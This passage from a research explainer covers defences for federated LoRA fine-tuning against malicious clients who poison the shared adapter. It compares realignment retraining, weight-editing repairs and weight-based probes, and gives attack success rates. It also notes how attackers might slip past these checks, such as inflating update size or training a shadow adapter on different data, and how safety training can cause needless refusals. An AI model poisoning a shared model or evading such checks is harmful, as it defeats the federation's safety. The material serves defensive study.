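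Over the whole run, the 2,500 repair steps equal two full passes through the repair data. The server could have spent the same 160 minutes on one long repair at the end. Noh and Baek didn't try this, so their results don't show whether repairing in every round gives a safer final model than waiting.

The three studies differ widely in how much repair they use. The table counts the steps that the shared adapter goes through in sequence.

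| Study | When the repair happens | Federated training steps | Repair steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Once, after round 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Noh and Baek | After each of 50 rounds | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Li and colleagues | In the last 4 of 14 rounds | 500 | 200 |

A server could also repair every ten rounds, or only when the model fails a safety test. With Noh and Baek's settings, repairing every ten rounds would take 16 minutes in total. But an attack that can do most of its damage in five rounds would leave the clients with an unsafe model for much of the time between repairs.

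### Does it matter if the repair comes late?

Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that waiting to retrain doesn't make the damage much harder to remove. After the malicious clients left in round 5, nine honest clients continued training alone until about round 11. Four rounds of training by the "alignment clients" still undid the attack.

The delay was only about five rounds, which is a short test. Ye and colleagues' final repair is better evidence on this point because it worked after 100 rounds with attackers present throughout.

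In Li and colleagues' experiment, alignment clients did the retraining rather than the server. The server could get much the same effect by running those clients on its own machines or by training the merged adapter directly. Asking outside parties to retrain would be risky because only alignment clients take part in the last rounds, so no honest majority would outweigh a malicious one.

Realignment lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B by up to 3% on MedQA, which the honest clients had trained on, and by 20% on MetaMathQA, which covers mathematics, a subject none of the clients had trained on. The paper's abstract says that realignment "significantly sacrifices" accuracy on the target task, but a loss of at most 3% on MedQA hardly supports that.

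The skill lost in a repair could be a reason to repair earlier, while honest clients are still training. Their later updates may restore some of that skill, at least on their own tasks, whereas no training follows a final repair. Li and colleagues stopped the honest clients before the repair began, so their experiment doesn't test this. They name safety training during the federated rounds as a direction for future work.

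### Why safety training can erase other skills

Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as the drop in reasoning performance from just before safety training to just after, so there is no tax if performance stays level or rises. By the same logic, Noh and Baek's repair had no tax on helpfulness, even though the repaired model was still less helpful than the original.

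Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training on the DirectRefusal dataset lowered the reasoning accuracy of two models by about 15 points each. Training on a second dataset, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is largely the style of the data. Other models or people usually write safety datasets, so the answers differ in style from those of the model being trained. Learning to imitate them changes how the model answers everything, including mathematics problems. DirectRefusal is an extreme case because its examples contain short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal. A model trained on a thousand of these may learn to stop reasoning early.

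To test this, Xie and colleagues had the model being repaired, s1.1-7B, rephrase the safety data before they trained it on that data. The model's average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal data, but only to 48.7% with the rephrased data. Safety rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original data and to 96.3% with the rephrased data.

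With another dataset, STAR-1, rephrasing helped much less. It raised accuracy from 40.7% to only 44.1%, so style can't be the whole explanation.

The amount of training data also affects accuracy. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second test, they kept the total at 600 and increased the rephrased share from none to all, which raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both tests appear to include the same case, 600 examples with none rephrased, but the scores are 16.4% and 29.0%. Results evidently vary a lot, though not enough to account for either trend.

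These experiments mostly retrained all of the model's weights, while a federated server retrains only a small adapter. In Xie and colleagues' one test with LoRA adapters, training on rephrased data raised safety to 98.7% and left reasoning accuracy at 59.2%, slightly above where it started. The original data can't serve as a comparison because the adapter model trained on it scored exactly the same as the untrained model on three safety tests, which suggests that the training had barely taken effect.

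Like safety data, harmful conversations may erode a model's skills. Li and colleagues tested an attack on Phi-3.5-Mini while all the honest clients trained it on medical questions. With plain averaging, the model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 80.0% to 71.1%. It stayed above 79% with DnC and ClippedClustering, the two aggregation rules that blocked the attack, so the loss probably came from the attackers' data rather than the medical training. If the server measures skill only after the repair, the attack's damage could look like an effect of the repair.

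### Why Ye and colleagues saw little loss

Ye and colleagues mixed ordinary questions and answers into their repair data, which is probably the main reason MT-1 changed so little in most of their tests. Li and colleagues' alignment clients trained only on conversations about harmlessness.

Li and colleagues also used a high learning rate, which lets a few steps change the model a great deal, for better or worse.

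The choice of test matters as well. MT-1 measures general helpfulness, and the ordinary examples in the repair data were similar everyday questions. Mathematics and medical exams have definite right answers and need skills that the repair data didn't cover. Ye and colleagues' programming test is closer to these exams, and the repaired model did no worse on it than the attacked one. But their models started from a pretrained Llama 2 with little specialised skill to lose.

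### Protecting skills without the clients' data

The simplest way to preserve a skill during the repair is to include training data for it, but the server doesn't have the clients' data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* raises this problem and has the clients do the safety training instead. Each of ten clients had 500 examples, 15 of which (3%) were safety data. The resulting model scored 95 on MD-Judge, compared with 38.5 without the safety data, and the MT-1 scores were almost identical at 4.23 and 4.24.

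A little safety data can make the model much safer without making it less helpful, at least when every client cooperates. That baseline had no attackers, and a malicious client could leave the safety data out. Honest clients could still use it to make the attack harder, but the server would also need its own repair.

For that repair, the server can mix its safety data with public data from the clients' field, such as medical exam questions for a hospital federation. This should protect the skill better than everyday questions do, though it can't replace anything found only in the private records.

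When a model trains on a mix of safety and task data, an update that improves performance on one can worsen performance on the other. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) found such conflicts in more than 35% of gradients, and harmful prompts in the task data made them more common. *DataRx* (2026) tested random mixing across several safety datasets and models and found the results "highly inconsistent". A server therefore needs to test its own mixture on both safety and the clients' tasks.

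If no suitable public data exists, the merged model could generate some. *GR-SAP* (2026) uses this idea, called generative replay, for the opposite problem. Companies seldom publish the data they used to make a model safe, so the method substitutes the model's own answers to a set of prompts. Mixing these answers into later training is meant to preserve the model's safety.

A federated server could do the same for task skill by collecting the merged model's answers to medical questions before the repair and mixing them with the safety examples. This should work best for skills the model has already learned well, because training on wrong answers would reinforce its mistakes. The server would also have to check that the answers didn't reproduce private text from the clients' records.

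### How short can a repair be?

The other way to limit the loss is to retrain less. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models with a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the model declines to help.

Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 96.7% after training on a database task mixed with 100 harmful examples. Ten passes over a single safety example reduced that rate to zero and lowered the database task score from 97.3 to 97.1. The same repair reduced the attack success rate from over 98% to 17.0% on Mistral 7B and 10.3% on Qwen2.5 7B, slightly below each model's rate before the harmful training. More safety examples improved safety only a little and made the models worse at the task.

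Zhang and colleagues attribute this to different refusals pushing the weights in nearly the same direction. They used a singular value decomposition to break the training gradient for a single refusal into directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 largest directions accounted for 92% of the gradient's squared size and overlapped heavily with those for a whole batch of refusals. One well-chosen example can therefore have much of the effect of many, but the choice matters. On Llama 2, a general refusal brought the attack success rate to zero, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%.

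In their test on Llama 2, this repair took 0.02 GPU hours, or just over a minute. At that rate, a server could repair the model after each of 50 rounds using about one GPU hour in total, compared with nearly 11 GPU hours for Noh and Baek's repairs.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test their method in a federation, where attackers can return in the next round. All their models had been through safety training before the attack, so the method might do much less for a model like Ye and colleagues' pretrained Llama 2.

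Retraining on very few examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Xie and colleagues retrained s1.1-7B separately on ten examples from each of three safety datasets, and its average safety rose from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%. But on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share it answered without needless refusal fell from 100% to between 30% and 52%. The ten examples from one dataset, R1-ACT, were all harmful requests, and training on them gave a share of 43.8%. Training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which also teaches the model to recognise harmless requests, gave 81.2%.

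Zhang and colleagues' tests of database queries and general knowledge would probably miss this problem, because few of the questions sound dangerous. The problem could matter a great deal to a federation of hospitals, where doctors may have good reason to ask what dose of a drug is lethal.

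## Can the server repair the merged adapter by editing its weights instead of retraining?

The server can probably repair the merged adapter this way if the federation started from a model that already had safety training. Several methods restore most of a fine-tuned model's refusals by calculating new weights, and the server could apply the same calculation to a merged adapter. But researchers appear to have tested these methods only on models that a single party fine-tuned, not on federated adapters. None of the defenses that Ma and colleagues compared in October 2026 edits the merged weights.

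Developers of open models often release both a pretrained base model and a chat model with safety training. Subtracting the base weights from the chat weights shows what the further training changed. The editing methods assume that this difference, or one like it, marks the directions in the weights that matter for safety.

### How Safe LoRA corrects a layer

The simplest method comes from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. For each weight matrix that the adapter changes, they compute the difference between the aligned and unaligned models, and a matrix $P$ that projects onto the subspace spanned by its columns:

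$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

Let $\Delta W = BA$ be the adapter's change to that weight matrix. Multiplying it by $P$ keeps the part inside the subspace and discards the rest. Safe LoRA then compares the original and projected updates by cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\, P\Delta W\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|P\Delta W\|}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the projected update replaces the original. Otherwise the layer keeps its original update, which preserves what the model learned there.

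Suppose a layer has only two weights, and safety training moved them by $V = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the adapter changes the weights by $(2, -1)$, the projected update is $(0.72 - 0.48,\; 0.96 - 0.64) = (0.24, 0.32)$. Its length is 0.40 and the original update's is 2.24, so their ratio $s$ is 0.18. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA would replace this update. The table shows two other updates.

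| Update | Projected update | Similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.18 | Replaced |
| (1, 2) | (1.32, 1.76) | 0.98 | Kept |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.00 | Kept |

The last update restores the unaligned model's weights exactly, yet it gets the highest possible score. A subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite, so $s$ is never negative, and an update that reverses safety training scores as high as one that reinforces it. Safe LoRA can only catch updates that point outside the subspace.

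Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster version, which replaces $P$ with $C = VV^\top/\|V\|$. Computing $C$ takes 8.6 milliseconds per layer on an H100 GPU, compared with 2.2 seconds for $P$. The two agree in the example above only because $V$ has length 1. In general, $C$ keeps more of an update along directions that safety training changed strongly, and doubling $V$ doubles the result, so $C$ isn't a true projection.

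This unequal weighting may be why the method works. The attention matrices in Llama 2 7B are square, and if $V$ is square and has full rank, its columns span the whole space, so $P$ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. The exact version did lower harmfulness, however, so either $V$ lacked full rank or numerical errors in the inversion contributed.

### How well Safe LoRA worked

In the first test, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on only 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate, measured by the absence of refusal phrases, rose from 3.03% to 95.76%. Correcting every layer brought it back to 3.03% and returned the helpfulness score on MT-Bench to 6.34, close to the original 6.31. The correction may have cancelled nearly all the fine-tuning, which would lose nothing useful here because all the examples were harmful.

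In a more realistic test, Hsu and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. Correcting 7 of the 64 adapted matrices cut the attack success rate from 45.45% to 8.79%, and the summary score fell by less than one point. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, they had to correct about 35% of the matrices, and the attack success rate fell only from 20.61% to 10.30%.

Safe LoRA also helped when nobody had added harmful data. After fine-tuning on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 86.67%. Safe LoRA reduced it to 6.67% and raised the MT-Bench score from 5.06 to 5.62.

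### Blending with a safe adapter

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity score to pick out layers, but they don't project them. Instead they blend each layer with the matching layer of a second adapter, trained to be safe:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}.$$

The safe adapter comes from training the original chat model on up to 2,500 harmful prompts with safe answers. It needs to be trained only once, because the same adapter can repair models fine-tuned for different tasks.

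In tests on four models fine-tuned on mathematics or biomedical questions, SafeMERGE left fewer harmful answers than Safe LoRA every time. With Qwen2 7B trained on mathematics, 25.3% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe before the repair, 22.3% after Safe LoRA and 8.2% after SafeMERGE. Some of this advantage probably comes from the extra safety training rather than from a better way of editing. After SafeMERGE, for example, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than before fine-tuning, with 8.8% unsafe answers against 11.3%.

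None of the fine-tuning data was harmful, so these tests provide little evidence about poisoning. The best blends also kept 60% to 90% of the fine-tuned update in each selected layer. Keeping that much makes sense when the update mostly holds useful skills, but a poisoned layer might need a much larger share of the safe adapter.

### Shrinking gradually

Both methods need a threshold. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) avoids one by shrinking parts of every layer by different amounts.

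A weight matrix turns inputs into outputs, so they find the main directions of $V$ on both sides and split the update into four blocks. One block lies in the safety subspace on both sides, two lie in it on one side only, and the last lies entirely outside. The first block stays as it is. Each of the others is multiplied by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{aligned}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}},$$

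where $E_b$ is the sum of squared entries in block $b$. Suppose the aligned block holds 5% of this total, the outside block 75% and the two mixed blocks 10% each. Then $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 10% of the total, so the outside block shrinks to 12% of its original size and the mixed blocks to 50%. Even a block that held the entire update would keep about 5% of its size.

CSULoRA was tested on harsher training data than Djuhera and colleagues used, with 1,000 unsafe examples from BeaverTails among 19,000 instruction-following examples. Training on this data raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.2 3B from 2.69% to 60.58%, and CSULoRA reduced it to 1.73%. The model kept about 60% of its gain in instruction-following. On Gemma 3 4B, CSULoRA reduced the rate from 48.85% to 1.35%, and instruction-following improved slightly.

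Safe LoRA's results in the same experiment show that a fixed threshold can work much better on one model than on another. At the default of 0.5, it left the attack success rate at 62.12% on Llama but cut it to 4.04% on Gemma. At 0.35, the value that had worked for Llama 2, Safe LoRA corrected so few parts that the results hardly changed.

### Adding safety back

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) leave the harmful update in place and add a correction to counteract it. They first fine-tune a safe model on 500 harmful question-and-answer pairs to make an unsafe copy, then subtract the copy's weights from the safe model's weights to get a "safety vector", $\delta$.

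An earlier method, RESTA, adds such a vector to the damaged model whole. Zhou and colleagues argue that it also contains changes that suppress general abilities, so they try to add only the useful part. They run 128 harmful queries with refusals through the safe model and record each layer's activations. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in those activations, and the method keeps enough of them to retain a chosen share of the information, as measured by entropy. If $Q$ is the matrix that projects onto these directions, with extra weight on the strongest, the repaired weights are

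$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\, Q\,\delta.$$

The repair raised the AdvBench refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B, trained to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic, from 4% to 100%, while classification accuracy went from 63% to 64%. RESTA gave a refusal rate of 33% and reduced accuracy to 25%. Zhou and colleagues also prepared sets of 500, 2,500 and 25,000 harmful examples to mix into the training data, and found no significant change in refusals or accuracy as the harmful share grew.

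These results are impressive, but a topic-sorting test would probably miss needless refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The table compares the four methods. Each paper used different tests, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows. The LSSF values are 100% minus the refusal rate.

| Method | Model | Harmful training data | Harmful answers, before and after | Task score, before and after |
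|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 of 1,100 examples | 45.5%, 8.8% | 50.7, 49.8 (summaries) |
| SafeMERGE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 28.3%, 8.8% | 78.2, 78.5 (mathematics) |
| CSULoRA | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 1,000 of 20,000 examples | 60.6%, 1.7% | 83.0, 79.2 (instructions) |
| LSSF | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mixed with 50,000 task examples | 96%, 0% | 63, 64 (classification) |

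### Do harm and skill lie in different directions?

An edit could remove harmful learning and keep useful learning if the two changed the weights in separate directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such a separation in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find it (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025).

Researchers trained each model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers from BeaverTails. They projected both updates onto the main directions of the difference between the aligned and base models' weights, much as Safe LoRA does. These directions held about the same share of each update. Keeping them preserved more mathematical skill than keeping random directions, but also more harmful behavior. Training seems to have a large effect along these directions, whatever it teaches.

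A second experiment is closer to the server's problem because it trained models on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. The table shows how much of the resulting gain in accuracy and rise in harmfulness remained when the projection kept half the directions.

| Model | Accuracy gain kept | Added harm kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 62% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 45% |

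Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the main alignment directions and keeping the rest. This lowered harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced accuracy more. Harmfulness and accuracy were no easier to separate in any single layer. When they compared the main directions of each update, the harmful and mathematical updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the reversed alignment difference.

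However, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training). Training a LoRA adapter cut the success rate of a different set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.45% and lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by only one point. Training all the weights on the same data reduced the MMLU score from 54.5 to 9.3. The adapter's changes were largely at right angles to the main directions of the original weights.

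Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B against jailbreaks. The fine-tuning made the model safer but cut its instruction-following score from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the low-rank part of the weight change to the original model, it refused 98% of AdvBench prompts, the same rate as the fine-tuned model, and scored 81.9 on instruction-following.

The findings can all be true, because adding safety and removing harm are different operations. Mou and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues show that a small, well-chosen change can add refusals without damaging much else. Ponkshe and colleagues show that cutting a mixed update along straight lines tends to remove harm and skill together. This favours SafeMERGE and LSSF, which add a safe component, over Safe LoRA, which only takes something away. (It doesn't rule out screening. Tao and colleagues can often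 recognise a malicious client's whole update, but that is easier than separating harm from skill after the merge.)

CSULoRA also only removes something from the adapter, and it worked well. Perhaps refusals return once the harmful change is weak enough, while useful skills survive the same weakening. If so, shrinking the whole adapter uniformly might work nearly as well as finding a safety subspace. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues didn't compare the two, and they acknowledge that their subspace may be mixed with directions unrelated to safety.

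Djuhera and colleagues include a baseline that merges the fine-tuned model with the chat model it started from, which has much the same effect as shrinking every part of the update. In all eight of their main comparisons, merging left fewer harmful answers than Safe LoRA on the DirectHarm test but reduced task performance more. The differences were small for Llama 3.1 trained on mathematics, where merging gave 13.5% harmful answers and 77.1% accuracy, compared with 15.1% and 77.9% for Safe LoRA. With Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy was over 12 points lower with merging than with Safe LoRA. Choosing which layers to edit therefore seems to help, even if the chosen directions aren't specific to safety.

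### What would carry over to a federated adapter

The server can run Safe LoRA and CSULoRA without client data, provided it can download an aligned model and its base version. If the developer has published only the aligned model, the server can fine-tune a copy on harmful examples to make an unaligned substitute for the base version. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, this gave nearly the same results as using the base version.

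The edited adapter can also stay the same size. Since $C(BA) = (CB)A$, Safe LoRA only has to change $B$, and clients can receive the result like any other adapter. Computing $C$ for the 64 matrices in Llama 2 7B would take about half a second in total, and the server could reuse it because $V$ never changes, so a repair in every round would be practical. If the merging rule also moves part of the clients' changes into the frozen weights, as FedEx-LoRA does, the server would have to correct that part too.

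Repeated edits could gradually erase what the model learned from honest clients. If each repair shrank a useful part of the adapter to 70% of its size, only about 3% of that part would remain after ten repairs, unless further client training restored it. The server could avoid this by continuing to train an unedited adapter and giving clients an edited copy, but the unedited adapter would keep accumulating harm.

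### What might not carry over

The biggest obstacle is that shrinking an update moves the weights back toward the starting model, which restores safety only if that model was safe. Hsu and colleagues and the later studies all started with chat or instruct models. Ye and colleagues started with a pretrained Llama 2, so removing their adapter would leave a model that had never learned to refuse. SafeMERGE and LSSF could add some safety from elsewhere, but their safe components came from models that already followed instructions and refused harmful requests. For a federation that starts from a pretrained model, realignment by further training is the better-tested option.

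Attackers may also supply a larger share of the training than in most of these tests. In the common federated setup, malicious clients provide 30% of the updates on average, while harmful examples made up 5% of the data in the CSULoRA experiment and 9% in the Safe LoRA experiment. Averaging could make the problem easier if honest clients' changes dilute the harm, but no experiment shows how the similarity score behaves on the cross terms that averaging creates.

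These edits also need tuning. Djuhera and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.65 and 0.75 worked best, twice the value Hsu and colleagues used for Llama 2, and the best choice also depended on the blending weight. LSSF has its own settings for how many directions to keep and how strongly to add them. A server can adjust these settings by testing several edited adapters on harmful prompts, which is quick because none of them needs retraining. Measuring how much task skill an edit removes is harder because the clients hold the task data. The server could ask clients to score two or three candidates on their own tasks, but a malicious client could then give the highest score to the least safe one.

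## Can the server recognise a poisoned adapter from its weights?

The server probably can, provided it has labelled examples of similar attacks and the attackers don't try to hide. Tao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the weights of LoRA adapters. In the first 20 rounds of training Llama 3.1 8B, it flagged every malicious client's update and between 2.5% and 17% of honest ones. When each client also trained a second adapter purely for inspection, the classifier made almost no mistakes.

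This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who found no separate groups when they compared client updates by cosine similarity. They made that comparison in round 100, with two clients on each of three ordinary and two harmful datasets.

### Why both results can be true

Cosine similarity compares whole updates, and much of an update may reflect the topics, style and length of the client's examples rather than harm. Harmful training could add a small component that all malicious clients share and still barely change the angle between two updates.

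Suppose every update has length 1. Malicious training shifts it by 0.1 along some direction $u$, honest training shifts it by 0.1 the opposite way, and the rest of the update, $e_i$, lies at right angles to $u$. With $y_i = 1$ for a malicious client and $-1$ for an honest one,

$$x_i = 0.1\,y_i u + e_i, \qquad x_i \cdot x_j = 0.01\,y_i y_j + e_i \cdot e_j.$$

The second expression is the cosine similarity of clients $i$ and $j$. Other things being equal, the similarity between two malicious clients is only 0.02 higher than between a malicious client and an honest one. Ordinary differences between datasets could easily hide that gap. But the component of each update along $u$ is 0.1 for every malicious client and −0.1 for every honest one, which separates them perfectly.

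The server has to find $u$ among tens of thousands of directions. DnC finds the direction along which the updates vary most, which may well reflect topic or style. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn which differences go with harm and ignore larger ones that don't.

Tao and colleagues' setup also made detection easier. Each of their federations had one honest dataset and one harmful one, whereas Ye and colleagues mixed five datasets. Tao and colleagues' detection rates also come from early rounds rather than round 100. Neither group tested a trained classifier on Ye and colleagues' ten clients, so it's unclear how well one would do there.

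Tao and colleagues also plot the updates of honest and malicious clients as separate groups, but this is weak evidence. They made the plots partly with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the projection that best separates the groups. When each example has far more coordinates than there are examples, some projection will separate the groups under almost any labelling, even a random one. The classifier's success on updates it hadn't trained on is stronger evidence.

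### How the probe works

Tao and colleagues call their classifier a probe. It looks only at the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. For each one, the server subtracts the values at the start of the client's local training from the values after step $t$. It flattens these changes into one long list $x$, scales the list to length 1, and applies logistic regression:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x}{\|x\|}, \qquad s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c).$$

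The weights $a$ and the constant $c$ come from training. The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the probe classifies an update as malicious if $s$ is at least 0.8.

Scoring an update takes very little computation. The adapter's size, 3.41 million parameters, is consistent with adapting two attention matrices per layer. If so, $x$ has 40,960 entries, or 1.2% of the adapter, and scoring takes about one multiplication per entry.

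Because of the scaling, the score depends on an update's direction, not its size. This makes it easier to compare a client's first step with its tenth, which will usually have moved the weights further. But a client could triple the size of its update without changing its score, so the server would still need a separate cap on size.

Tao and colleagues don't explain why they chose $B$ over $A$, but the mathematics of LoRA suggests a reason. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, the gradients for the two adapter matrices are

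$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top G.$$

A new adapter starts with $B = 0$, so the gradient for $A$ is zero and the first step changes only $B$. Early in training, the effect of the client's data therefore appears mainly in $B$.

To get labelled examples, Tao and colleagues simulate a federation before the real one begins. Half of the simulated clients are malicious. All the simulated clients use the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the real clients, and they train on different examples from the same datasets. The probe trains on the updates from the first 10 rounds and then stays fixed.

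This would be practical for a server. A full run of 100 rounds took 2 hours and 35 minutes, so 10 simulated rounds should take about 15 minutes on the same hardware. With three clients per round and ten steps per client, those 10 rounds would produce 300 labelled updates.

### Inspecting steps, final updates or a shadow adapter

Tao and colleagues tried the probe in three places. At the client level, it scores only the final update, which the server receives anyway.

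At the step level, it scores the adapter after each of the client's ten local steps per round. A server doesn't normally see these intermediate steps, and sending ten copies of the first layer's $B$ matrices would add about 12% to the client's upload.

At the shadow level, each client trains a second adapter that is never merged into the shared model. This shadow adapter's learning rate stays constant while the main adapter's falls. The probe scores the shadow adapter after every step. The server has to trust the client to train both adapters on the same data, but a malicious client could use different data for each.

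The shadow adapter doubled the number of trained parameters to 6.82 million and raised GPU memory from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes. The extra parameters take up only a few megabytes, so the extra memory was probably used to run a second copy of the whole model in parallel. Training took only five minutes longer. A client with less memory could train the two adapters in turn, but this would take more time.

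The client-level probe caught all malicious training, the step-level probe caught at least 97.1% of malicious steps, and the shadow-level probe caught at least 99.3%. The three versions differed much more in how often they raised false alarms. The table gives the percentage of honest updates or steps that each one wrongly flagged on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Honest and malicious data | Malicious clients | Step level | Client level | Shadow level |
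|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 20% | 15.22 | 13.04 | 0 |
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 50% | 17.24 | 13.79 | 0 |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 20% | 7.83 | 4.35 | 0 |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 50% | 8.62 | 6.90 | 0 |
| LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 20% | 16.74 | 13.04 | 0 |
| LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 50% | 14.14 | 17.24 | 0 |
| WildChat, MaliciousGen | 20% | 9.35 | 6.52 | 0 |
| WildChat, MaliciousGen | 50% | 18.28 | 13.79 | 0 |

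These percentages come from small samples. The client-level figures are consistent with a total of 60 updates, from three clients in each of 20 rounds. In the first row, the probe flagged 6 of 46 honest updates (13.04%) and all 14 malicious ones, so 6 of its 20 flags were wrong.

The same caution applies to the shadow adapter's perfect scores. Even if the 46 honest updates were independent, a detector with a 6% false-alarm rate would flag none of them about one time in twenty. The updates came from at most eight honest clients, so they were not independent.

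False alarms matter more when attackers are rare. If 10 of 1,000 updates were malicious and the probe wrongly flagged 13.04% of the honest ones, it would flag 129 honest updates and at most 10 malicious ones. Excluding every flagged client would then discard far more honest training than harmful training, which is one reason to reduce flagged clients' weight in the merge instead.

Tao and colleagues don't report detection rates for Qwen2.5-7B. But with some datasets, the step-level and client-level versions left the merged Qwen model much less safe than the shadow version did, so the probe may have made more mistakes on that model.

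### Why the starting adapter matters

The probe works only if the real clients start from the same random $A$ matrices as the simulated ones. By the gradient formula, the first change to $B$ depends on $GA^\top$, so the same data, and hence the same $G$, changes $B$ differently when $A$ is different. A probe that has learned which entries of $B$ indicate harm under one $A$ therefore can't detect harm under another.

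Even two adapters that do exactly the same thing can get different scores. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$,

$$(BR^{-1})(RA) = BA.$$

The adapters $(B, A)$ and $(BR^{-1}, RA)$ change the model identically, but their $B$ matrices differ, and the probe sees only $B$.

Tao and colleagues warn that a shared starting point may be hard to guarantee. It should be fairly easy in standard federated fine-tuning, because the server sends every client the same adapter and only has to run its simulation from that adapter before sending it out. It is harder if clients create their own adapters, or if the server wants to reuse a probe from an earlier federation.

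A server that changes the base model also needs a new probe. Tao and colleagues expect a probe to transfer poorly even between checkpoints of one model, because the same training data can change each checkpoint's weights differently. The server can repeat the simulation with the same labelled data, which takes time but requires no new information.

### Why the probe gets worse over time

As the shared model learns, the same client data produces different updates. The merged $A$ matrices also move away from their starting values, and the learning rate falls. Tao and colleagues found that the step-level and client-level probes became steadily less precise over the rounds, so a growing share of their flags fell on honest clients. The shadow-level probe stayed stable, presumably because the shadow adapter stayed close to the probe's training conditions.

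For the step-level and client-level versions, Tao and colleagues therefore judge clients only in the first 20 rounds and keep those judgements for the remaining 80. This works with ten clients, since the server will almost certainly have drawn each of them by round 20. With 100 clients and three drawn per round, it would still have no judgement on about 54% of them.

Retraining the probe every 10 or 20 rounds might be better. The server could start new simulated clients from the current shared adapter and learn what harmful updates look like at that stage. This would take about 15 minutes each time and use less compute than asking every client to train a shadow adapter. Tao and colleagues kept the probe fixed, so it is unknown how much accuracy retraining would recover.

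### Does the probe recognise harm or just the dataset?

The probe may have learned to recognise BeaverTails rather than harmful data in general, because its training examples came from the same datasets that the real clients used. Datasets differ in many ways unrelated to safety, such as the length of their answers. Any of these differences could help the probe tell malicious clients from honest ones in the experiment but be useless with other datasets.

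A better test would train the probe on BeaverTails and then try it on clients using MaliciousGen, or on harmful data from another source not used in training. The honest clients' data should also differ between training and testing. Tao and colleagues used only general chatbot conversations for these clients, while a real federation might include a hospital, a law firm and a team of programmers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, mixing medical and mathematical clients was enough to make the older aggregation rules fail.

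The formula suggests how the probe would treat unfamiliar data. If an update is orthogonal to $a$, then $a^\top\tilde{x} = 0$ and the score is $\sigma(c)$, whatever the update contains. The probe would therefore pass all such updates or flag them all, whether they came from new kinds of attack or new kinds of honest work.

The server can reduce this risk by using more varied data in its simulations. Its honest examples could include public medical, legal and programming data, and its harmful examples could draw on many sources. These examples would still be guesses, because the clients keep their data private.

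### Backdoored adapters leave a different mark

Researchers have also tried to recognise bad adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one. They mostly look for backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Even thorough testing may miss a backdoor if the tester doesn't know the trigger, so a check that needs only the weights is attractive.

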